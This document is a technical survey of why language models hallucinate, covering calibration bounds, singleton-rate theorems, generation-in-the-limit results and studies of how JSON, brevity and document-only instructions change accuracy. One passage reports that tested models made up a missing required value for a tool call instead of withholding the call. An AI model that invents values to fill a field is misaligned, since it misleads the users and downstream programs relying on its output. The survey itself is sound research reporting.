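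| What the model replies | δ | Lowest error rate the bound allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, equally often | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I don't know" 40% of the time, otherwise a random date | 0.40 | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| "I don't know" every time | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 January every time | 0.997 | 0% | 99.7% |

Abstaining on 40 percent of the questions lowers the error rate by about 40 percentage points and raises δ by the same amount. A model that stops hallucinating about facts it could not have learned must therefore lose some of the calibration it had after pretraining. The model that always answers 1 January loses about as much calibration without making fewer errors, so losing calibration is not enough to reduce errors.

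The ratio matters because the argument depends on there being many wrong answers. A request to name any month except May has eleven valid answers and one wrong one, so the ratio is 11 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Even a month picked at random is right eleven times in twelve.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises the loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose the texts in T make up 30 percent of the training text but 40 percent of the model's output. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling has size δ, so a model with a large δ has not fully minimised its loss. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

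OpenAI's test results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, the tests measured calibration on four options rather than δ, so they support the argument only indirectly.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem by itself, because where the phrase appears does not depend on what the model knows. If "I don't know" is the answer to 30 percent of the text's questions about strangers and a date is the answer to the rest, a calibrated model will abstain 30 percent of the time and guess the other 70 percent.

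These results don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but its δ is large and it leaves out most of what is true. They argue that hallucinations persist through later training partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

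### Questions with no way to abstain

Abstaining is impossible when a question has C options, exactly one of which is right, and the model must choose one. For this case, Kalai and colleagues prove that at least one threshold t satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}(t)$$

The bound no longer includes a miscalibration term, so it holds however the model distributes its probability. If the model cannot tell right options from wrong ones at any threshold, err_iiv is 1/2 and the error rate is at least 1 − 1/C, which is 75 percent for four options and 50 percent for two.

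When a prompt lists four dates and requires the model to answer with one letter, a blind guess is wrong 75 percent of the time instead of 99.7 percent. But a model that knows nothing about the person can no longer achieve an error rate of zero by declining to answer.

### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already estimated how often a model has to deal with facts it has never seen, which Theorem 1 does not cover. It used a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Turing's method estimates that about 20 percent of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

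A calibrated model makes statements about unseen facts roughly as often as the text does. It can only guess at these facts, so nearly all of the statements are false. The facts that appear once, all of which the model may have memorised, are used only to estimate how many never appear.

With a probability of at least 99 percent, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

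Here MF is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. One example is a post saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts it writes of this kind.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training text is true, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last condition fails, for example, when people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits and invent fewer falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their title that hallucination is inevitable, since the bound on the hallucination rate falls as miscalibration rises.

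The 2026 paper extends the result to questions and abstentions. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. Kalai and colleagues sum this up with an example: if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The correction terms matter when there is little data. With sr at 0.2 and δ at zero, the formula gives 18 percent for 100 million training examples but only 8 percent for a million.

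The proof relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers the model never saw. The right answer to an unseen question can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, so a judge whose labels are already fixed will be wrong half the time on average.

The proven minimum error rate in this setting cannot be much higher, because a simple calibrated method nearly reaches it. Kalai and colleagues describe this method, which memorises every answer in the training text, abstains on unseen questions at the rate found in the text, and otherwise guesses. Its error rate exceeds sr by at most a term that shrinks as N grows.

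The bound does not explain every familiar hallucination. The capitals of countries appear many times, so sr is zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles. They also see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document that is in its prompt, since software could check the answer against the document.

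Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where many facts appeared only once. The result agrees with the theory, in which miscalibration can reduce errors, but it does not show how many true statements the model became less likely to produce.

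### A game with no corrections

Another group of theorems, which does not involve calibration, concerns learners that must eventually stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced this setting in 2024 and called it language generation in the limit. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and it can represent everything that is true. The learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite, and one of them, K, is the true one. An opponent reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. After each one, the learner must generate strings it has not yet seen, and nobody tells it when one is wrong. It succeeds if everything it generates from some point on belongs to K.

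Kleinberg and Mullainathan found an algorithm that succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that working out which candidate is K is impossible for most interesting lists. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that the algorithm succeeds by narrowing to more and more restrictive sets, which makes its output valid but may confine it to a very small part of K.

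Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner could avoid errors and also have breadth, meaning it can produce every string of K it has not yet seen. They call a lack of breadth "mode collapse", a term researchers also use for the loss of variety they measure in real models.

A small example shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose one candidate is the set of all integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some negative number up. A cautious learner that only generates numbers above the lowest it has seen will never make an error. But if K is the set of all integers, there are always infinitely many numbers in K that it cannot yet generate.

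No other learner can do better on every candidate. The opponent first acts as if K starts at −1 and reveals numbers from that set until the learner can generate exactly its unseen members. The opponent then reveals −2 and acts as if K starts there, and so on. If the learner never succeeds at some stage, the opponent stays at that stage and the learner fails on that candidate. If the learner succeeds at every stage, the opponent eventually reveals every whole number, and the learner has settled on too narrow a set infinitely many times.

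Kalavasis and colleagues prove the conflict for every list of candidates on which identifying K is impossible. Their proof covers any learner for which a procedure can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including any model that generates one token at a time with finite computation per token. If such a learner had breadth without errors, its outputs could be used to identify K, which Gold and Angluin had ruled out. Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list on which no learner of any kind can have breadth without errors, and further work extended this to a general condition.

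A learner is stable if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Allowing a stable learner to miss a finite number of true strings does not help. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) shows that unstable learners can sometimes achieve this weaker kind of breadth when stable ones cannot.

The strict definition of error limits what these theorems imply for real models. A learner counts as making errors if it gives any false string a probability above zero. Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so a chatbot that errs once in a billion replies counts as making errors, just like one that errs in half of them. The definition of breadth is less demanding, since a true string counts as covered even if the model would produce it only once in a billion replies. The theorems also do not show that every learner must make errors. The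 cautious learner in the example avoids them by giving up coverage.

### What negative examples change

The conflict disappears if the learner also sees false strings labelled as false. In the example with whole numbers, it can start by guessing that K contains all of them. Whenever it sees a number labelled as false, it drops that number and everything below it. If K is the set of all whole numbers, the first guess is correct and never changes. If K starts at −5, the learner eventually sees −6 labelled as false, and from then on its guess is exactly K.

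Kalavasis and colleagues prove that negative examples make error-free generation with breadth possible for every countable list of candidates. They see this as evidence for the value of human feedback after pretraining, since people can mark which of a model's outputs are wrong. The comparison is loose, because the learner in the theorem will eventually see any false string it needs, while people judge only a tiny fraction of what a chatbot might say. The result still suggests that feedback identifying particular falsehoods can help a model avoid errors while keeping its breadth, in a way that concentrating its existing answers cannot.

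A learner can also get negative examples by asking whether particular strings are valid. But *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which a learner can reach stable, valid output without any feedback, yet cannot certify that it has done so even when it can ask these questions.

### Covering part of the truth

Full breadth is a strict requirement, and recent work measures partial coverage instead. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) list the strings of K in a fixed order and measure the share of the first N that the learner ever generates, as N grows. The original algorithm's coverage can be zero on this measure. They found another algorithm that also eventually stops making errors but always covers a positive share.

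The best share any algorithm can guarantee is one half, according to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). Strings the learner has already seen don't count toward its share, and the opponent can reveal strings as fast as the learner generates them. A good overall share can hide large gaps, because dense coverage in one part of the list offsets sparse coverage in another. In the worst case, a learner that avoids errors cannot prevent such gaps. By analogy, a test that reports only a model's average variety could miss whole topics on which the model has stopped giving most of the true answers.

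Whether tolerating some errors increases coverage depends on the kind of coverage required and how soon it is required. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that may hallucinate at a fixed rate and finds collections of languages for which a higher rate brings no extra coverage. It leaves open whether a higher rate helps for any other collections. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a deadline for covering the truth. It proves strong impossibility results for meeting that deadline without errors, but shows that allowing rare hallucinations makes timely coverage possible again.

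Most of these guarantees hold only in the limit. *Language Generation* (2025) points out that the time a learner needs can depend arbitrarily on the true language and on the order of the examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner without breadth can reduce its chance of failure exponentially as it sees more random examples, but the constants in that rate depend on the unknown distribution. A developer therefore could not use either result to work out whether a particular model has seen enough text to stop making errors.

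## Instructions that restrict the form or length of an answer

The theorems on breadth and error concern idealised learners. People mostly narrow real models' answers by adding a short instruction to the prompt, such as "choose A, B, C or D", "reply in JSON", "be brief" or "use only this document". All four instructions make replies more uniform, but each removes something different from the reply.

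| Instruction | Wrong answers | Reasoning steps | Chance to object or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A, B, C or D | Leaves only three | Removes them if the reply must be one letter | Removes it unless an option provides it |
| Reply in JSON | Removes few | Often shortens them | Removes it if every field needs a value |
| Be brief | Removes few | Shortens or removes them | Leaves less room for it |
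| Use only this document | Removes those that the document does not support | Leaves them | Leaves it |

The changes in the first column can lower the error rate by themselves. The changes in the other two can raise it, because a model may need to write out its working to reach the right answer, and sometimes the only valid answer is an objection to the question.

### What a blind guess is worth

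As the birthday example showed, offering four options raises the chance that a blind guess is right from about 1 in 365 to 1 in 4. Suppose a model knows a share k of the birthdays in a test and guesses at the rest. If g is the chance that a guess is right, the model's score is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g$$

| Birthdays the model knows | Open question | Four options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 25% | 50% |
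| 20% | 20.2% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 60.1% | 70% | 80% |

A model that knows 20 percent of the birthdays makes errors on about 80 percent of the open questions and 60 percent of those with four options. It has learned nothing in between. To compare scores across formats, an evaluator can solve the equation for k:

$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

A score of 40 percent with four options then becomes 20 percent.

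This correction is too simple because it treats every fact as either known or unknown. The model that could only place Velde's birth in the 1840s was right half the time with four options, because it could rule out the two that fell outside that decade. The formula turns 50 percent into 33 percent, although without the options the model could have named the exact year only by luck. A list of options helps more when the model can easily rule out the wrong ones.

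Restricting the format of answers can raise the score of a model that does worse than chance. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave the small model SmolLM3-3B the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond. It scored 22.9 percent when it could answer freely, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score rose by 5.1 points when software forced the answers into JSON, and by 8.8 points when the software forced them into the document format LaTeX. Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to confining the model to valid options, not to better reasoning.

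### When none of the options is right

A list of options can also leave out the right answer. Suppose the options for the question about Velde are 1852, 1855, 1862 and 1870, and the model must answer with one letter. Every allowed answer is wrong, so the error rate is 100 percent however much the model knows.

The model's probabilities can hide the problem. Suppose that on the open question it gave these four years 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent, and the other 96 percent to different answers. If it keeps the same relative weights when limited to the four years, they get 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent. A developer who checks the probability of "1852" then sees 50 percent for an answer that got 2 percent on the open question. Adding "none of these" to the list provides a valid answer, but the model may still not pick it.

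Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation in *Phare*, a set of safety tests. They asked 17 models to turn users' requests into tool calls, which are short structured messages to another program, such as a flight-booking service. Some requests lacked a detail that the tool required. The models should have withheld the call, but they tended to make up the missing value. Accuracy fell more for these requests than for those with superfluous details or values that needed converting. Because the models were free not to make the call, the pressure to invent a value came from the blank field, not from a rule against abstaining.

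A format can also require a fact that the user never asked for. In one example, a user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the search tool accepts locations only as coordinates. The sample reply gives 4.2167° N, 9.4167° E, which is about 260 kilometres from the real town. The name "Kumbo" would have been correct, but the format did not allow it. Requiring coordinates made the question more specific, much like asking for a year when the model knows only the decade.

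### Forty-four models and a request for JSON

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether asking a model for JSON changes what it answers. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, with a label before each value, as in {"word": "oak"}.

The JSON version was based on Parikh's One-Word Census, which gave each of 44 models 31 prompts. Thirty had the form "Name a tree" and the other was "Pick a word". All ended with "Reply with one word only", and each model answered each prompt four times at a requested temperature of 1. The JSON version replaced that ending with a request for JSON and changed nothing else. Both versions contain a narrowing instruction, so the comparison measures what the JSON format adds to a one-word limit.

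Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual it is among the other 43 models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \hat{p}_{-m}(a)$$

Here p̂₋ₘ(a) is the share of the other models' answers that match answer a, with a small adjustment to keep it above zero. An answer that half of the others share scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter share scores 2. The mean fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON, equivalent to the share rising from 29 to 33 percent. On "Pick a word", the top answer, "serendipity", rose from 41 to 64 percent of replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

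The most common answer across all the models was the same in JSON as in chat for 28 of the 31 categories. In the other three, the models had only weakly favoured one answer in chat. For example, "butterfly" replaced "ant" as the most common insect. Less than 4 percent of the JSON answers were words that no model had given in chat. Parikh concludes that the JSON format makes models give their already common answers even more often.

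That description fits the pooled answers better than it fits single models. Parikh took 144 cases in which a model kept giving an answer other than the group's most common one, and sampled each 20 times in chat and 20 times in JSON. JSON significantly changed the distribution of answers in 53 percent of the cases, and in 29 percent the model switched to the group's most common answer. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. Lowering the temperature could not have that effect, because it never changes which answer is most likely.

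Each model repeated itself only slightly more in JSON than in chat, with the number of different answers divided by the number of samples falling from 0.42 to 0.39. The larger change was that different models gave the same answers more often. This could weaken checks that look for errors by comparing several models, since a shared format might make them agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. These prompts cannot show whether that happens on factual questions.

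Only six models showed a statistically significant change when tested individually, all towards the group. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Models that were already conventional could not become much more so.

Enforcing a format with software narrowed the answers barely more than asking for it in the prompt. Many providers let developers block any token that would break a chosen format, and Parikh used this feature on the 36 models that supported it. Their mean surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when software enforced it. The choice of format had a larger effect. XML, another data format, narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did, while two simpler formats, YAML and CSV, had no significant effect overall. Asking for the answer in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied.

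Parikh suspects that training models to use tools explains much of this, because tools usually take JSON or XML. But the experiment used only one wording for each format, so the wording may account for some of the differences between formats.

The study measures variety, not accuracy, because none of these prompts had a wrong answer. "Oak" and "baobab" are equally good answers when the prompt asks for a tree. Parikh argues that losing variety does no harm when only one value is correct, as when a program extracts a date from a form, but this is true only if the model favours the correct value.

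The census has since grown to 105 models and 96 questions, with eight answers to each. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) used answers from 94 of these models to identify which model had given them. Forty one-word answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent by chance. Models mostly agree on such questions, but a model that departs from the consensus tends to do so in the same way each time. In a test of 14 models, a model's most common answer was the same as it had been weeks or months earlier on 89 percent of questions.

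A model can give the same reply again and again even to a prompt with no single correct answer, such as "Name a smell". Repeated one-word answers to factual questions may reflect a similar tendency.

### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Whether a format also makes answers less accurate has been disputed since 2024. That year, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to reply in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter rules made their reasoning worse still. According to Parikh, Will Kurt replied that the problem was the prompts and the software that read the answers, not the formats. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a later causal analysis that supports the sceptics, having found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

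Lee and colleagues tried to find out where any loss comes from. They defined the format tax as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it must use a given format. They measured it for six open-weight models and four commercial ones, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition maths problems, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

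A format could do harm in two ways. The request might change how the model goes about the problem, or the software that enforces the format might distort the choice of tokens. Enforcement works by masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p_{\text{GCD}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]$$

GCD stands for grammar-constrained decoding, and the last factor is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Suppose that, for the first token of its answer to the question about Velde, a model gives "I" (the start of "I don't know") a probability of 0.7, "The" 0.1 and "18" 0.2. If the format allows only a four-digit year, masking raises the probability of "18" to 1, and the output doesn't show that the model would most likely have answered "I don't know".

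Masking can also favour the less likely of two allowed answers, because it accounts only for the next token. Suppose the only allowed years are 1847 and 1962. Without masking, the model starts with "18" 80 percent of the time, but then continues with "47" only 5 percent of the time, because "18" is usually the start of "18th century". It starts with "19" 20 percent of the time and then continues with "62" half the time. The probability of 1847 is therefore 4 percent and that of 1962 is 10 percent, so 1962 should be the answer in 71 percent of cases. Masking instead produces 1847 in 80 percent of cases, because it allows only "47" after "18".

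In the open models, enforcing a format with software lowered accuracy only slightly more than asking for it in the prompt. Average accuracy on the reasoning tasks was 61.5 percent with free answers, 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 percent when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56 to 92 percent but did not improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 that showed a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format.

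The formats in these tests had a separate field for reasoning, but the models still tended to write less of it. In 71 percent of pairs, the formatted reply was shorter than the free one, and models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format changed the length most, in either direction. A format without a reasoning field would restrict their reasoning more. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model confined to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only a limited class of problems.

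Letting the model reason before it formats its answer recovers most of the lost accuracy. In one method, the model answers freely and then puts its answer into the format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. In another, the model thinks in a hidden scratchpad before giving the formatted reply, which improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. With two calls, many models scored a few points higher than with their original free answers, so some of the benefit may come from the second call itself rather than from separating reasoning and formatting.

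Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when a prompt asked for a format. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better with a format than without one. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, made a similar gain because a format with a reasoning field led it to reason through puzzles it would otherwise have guessed at. Without a format, 16 percent of its answers to the puzzles were quick guesses with no reasoning.

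Enforcing a format can still greatly lower a model's score in some cases. GPT-5.4 nano solved 88.9 percent of the maths problems when it answered freely. When software forced it to write XML, its score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent on the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues think that developers had trained the newer model to produce JSON and that this skill did not carry over to XML.

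Two other papers from 2026, one by Ray and one by Li, Zhang and Lv, use the name "constraint tax". Parikh summarizes this work as showing that enforcement makes replies better formed but less often correct, and can stop models from calling tools. Parikh counts the format tax as part of the same effect, but this does not match Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the loss came from the request.

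The problem Kurt raised probably explains some of the early results. Lee and colleagues found that simple answer-reading software missed correct maths answers in some formats, which made the loss of accuracy look larger than it was. When they used a language model as the judge instead, some loss remained. Adding examples and descriptions of the format to the prompt did not remove most of it. The evidence suggests that smaller open models do lose a modest amount of accuracy on problems that need reasoning, and that training can remove this loss. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and four commercial models are too few to tell how widespread resistance to the loss is.

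### Short answers

Asking for brevity can also cut out reasoning, yet one study reports that it made large models much more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of these, or 7.7 percent, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four larger models, using three kinds of prompt.

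| Prompt | Larger models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on length | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief, such as a letter and one sentence | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% |

The brief prompt shortened the larger models' typical reply from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that long reasoning leads large models to abandon right answers, and that a little reasoning is better than a lot or none.

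The gain should be heavily discounted because Hakim chose problems that large models had failed on with the unlimited prompt. Almost any change of prompt would have led the models to solve some of them. If brevity made no difference to the other 92.3 percent of problems, a gain of 26.3 points on the chosen ones would add only 2 points overall. Two of the four "larger" models have 32 and 67 billion parameters, which is below the study's own threshold of 70 billion.

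Scoring also complicates the comparison. For multiple-choice questions, both short prompts asked for a letter but the unlimited prompt did not, and Hakim counted a reply as wrong if the software found no clear choice in it. A hand check of 200 replies found that the software had read 98.5 percent correctly overall, but it could have misread long replies more often.

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, ran eight models on the same five tests and told them to answer in increasingly clipped language. On the science and maths questions of MMLU-STEM, the small model Gemma-4-E4B appeared to gain 35.3 points from leaving out words such as "the" and "of". But the software had found an answer in only 49 percent of its full replies, compared with 88 percent of the clipped ones. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore count a gain only if the software found an answer in at least 95 percent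 of the full replies.

Their results support a weaker claim than Hakim's. On multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, models could answer in far fewer words without losing much accuracy, but the rest of the reply changed. At the mildest level of shortening, 51.9 percent of all replies from the six models that normally answer at length were correct but failed a test of whether the shortened reply and the model's own full reply imply each other. A reply can fail this test by leaving out detail, without contradicting the full reply. Even so, a reader who wants to check the reasoning then has different, and usually less, text to work from.

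Le Jeune and colleagues found the opposite effect of brevity on a different kind of question. They wrote 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical articles and similar material. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In a sample bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the French and Italian leaders. About half of the questions came with a neutral prompt, and the rest with an instruction to answer briefly. Three language models then judged whether each reply presented the satire as fact.

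Asking for short answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the false story, by up to 20 percent. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models, which may behave differently. The test also covers only one type of hallucination. If a question was reasonable and only the original answer was a joke, the judges accepted any other answer, even a wrong one.

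Both findings can be true because the questions need different kinds of answers. Each of Hakim's problems has a right answer that fits into a letter, a number or a yes or no. Extra words cannot make that answer more correct, but they give the model more chances to make a mistake. When a question assumes something false, a valid answer has to reject the assumption, and Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that asking for brevity leaves too little room to explain why it is false.

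Lack of room cannot be the whole explanation, since "No such plan exists" is only four words long. A request for a few words may also make the name of a country look like the expected kind of reply. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations, but researchers could do so by giving every model the same word limit and telling half of them that the question may contain a mistake.

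In Hakim's results, BoolQ falls between these extremes. The task is to read a passage and answer yes or no, and the brief prompt did not close the gap between large and small models, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that the models needed the extra words to connect facts from different sentences. Whether brevity is safe therefore depends more on how much the model has to work out in its visible reply, and on whether it should object to the question, than on the length of the final answer.

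### Answering only from a document

An instruction to use only a given document restricts an answer's sources but not its form. If the document gives Velde's birth year as 1847, the model should answer 1847. If the document does not mention his birth, the only valid reply is that it does not include the year. This holds even when the model could have given the right year from memory, so the instruction rules out some true answers along with the false ones.

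An instruction to answer only from a given document also changes what counts as an error. If the document wrongly gives the year as 1843 instead of 1847, a model has to give the false date to follow the instruction, and breaks the instruction if it gives the correct one. A model can therefore make few unsupported claims and still make many false ones.

A model given the right information in its prompt may still not keep to it. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024) tested two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, on tasks where the prompt contained everything needed. GPT-4 checked each reply, which counted as a hallucination if it contained even one unsupported detail.

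| Task | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from ten retrieved passages | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| Summarising parts of a meeting | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Writing a clinical report from a conversation | 47.0% | 50.2% |

These models are old and small, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Length may also explain part of the difference between tasks, since a long report has more places for an unsupported detail. The rates still show that a model can be given a supporting document and answer unfaithfully, but they do not isolate the effect of telling it to use only that document.

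Jones and colleagues then looked for a better instruction by training on a task that software can check exactly. The prompt gave a list of names and asked for the first few that began with a certain letter. Any name not on the list counted as a hallucination. Before training, both models kept to the list less than 17 percent of the time. The training kept the network fixed and adjusted only a set of numbers added to the system message, the standing instruction that comes before a user's prompt. It also rewarded the model for keeping its answers to a set of ordinary prompts unchanged.

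The learned addition also reduced hallucination on the real tasks. Orca's average hallucination rate fell from 25.8 to 18.3 percent, and its rate on clinical reports fell from 47.0 to 28.6 percent. Vicuna's average fell only from 35.9 to 33.4 percent. When Jones and colleagues retrained Vicuna's whole network on the list of names, without the ordinary prompts, it got better at the list, but its average hallucination rate on the real tasks rose to 58.2 percent.

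Document-only answers are easier for users to check than answers under the other three kinds of restriction. Someone with the document can see whether it supports a claim without knowing the answer beforehand. A bare letter, a JSON field or a three-word reply contains little that a reader can compare with anything.

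## Training a model to agree with itself

An instruction has an effect only while it is in the prompt, and a vote over 40 replies takes about 40 times as much computing as a single reply. Training can build the narrowing into the network, so that the model's first answer is usually the one that would have won the vote. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a way to do the heavy computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question. The developer needs questions for this training but not their answers.

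### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, a model samples several replies to a question, software gives each reply a score called a reward, and training then makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For maths problems, the reward is normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which requires an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that come from the model's own output and so need no key. Some measure how much probability the model gave to the words it wrote. Others measure agreement among its replies, and the simplest of these gives 1 to each reply that matches the majority answer and 0 to the rest.

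Suppose a developer applies the majority reward to the question about Velde's birth year, and ten samples contain "1847" five times, "1843" three times and "1848" twice. Each "1847" gets a reward of 1. GRPO, a common training algorithm, then compares each reward r with the others in the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The update makes replies with a positive "advantage", A, more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each "1847" gets +1 and every other reply gets −1, which makes the right answer, 1847, more likely.

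Now suppose the ten samples contain the wrong answer, "1843", five times and the correct answer, "1847", three times. The same calculation gives the three correct replies an advantage of −1, instead of the +1.53 they would get with an answer key, and the update makes the wrong answer more likely.

The table continues both cases for three rounds, assuming that each round doubles the odds of the majority answer.

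| Rounds | Average reward | Share correct if the majority is right | Share correct if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 89% | 89% | 7% |

The reward rises identically in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell them apart. Training also removes evidence of disagreement. Someone who takes a vote can see that the ten replies split five, three and two. Before training, two replies to this question agree 38 percent of the time, and after three rounds they agree 80 percent of the time, whether or not the majority is right. The majority reward also scores "I don't know" like any other answer. If three replies in ten abstain and five name the same year, the update makes the model abstain less often.

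Real training can go much further than three rounds. He et al. trained a small model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its share of the samples grew from between 7 and 15 percent to over 98 percent after 50 steps.

### Why the distribution sharpens

Developers often add a penalty to stop the trained model from moving too far from the starting one. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a reply y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives to it. Training then looks for the π that maximises

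$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, define a new distribution q that multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the total, Z:

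$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting q into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining sum is a divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals q. The optimal trained model is therefore q.

With the majority reward, the factor exp(r/β) is e^{1/β} for replies that give the majority answer and 1 for all others. The table above uses a factor of 2, which corresponds to a β of about 1.44. Replies that reach the same answer by different reasoning keep their relative probabilities, so in theory this reward reduces the variety of answers but not the variety of reasoning behind each answer.

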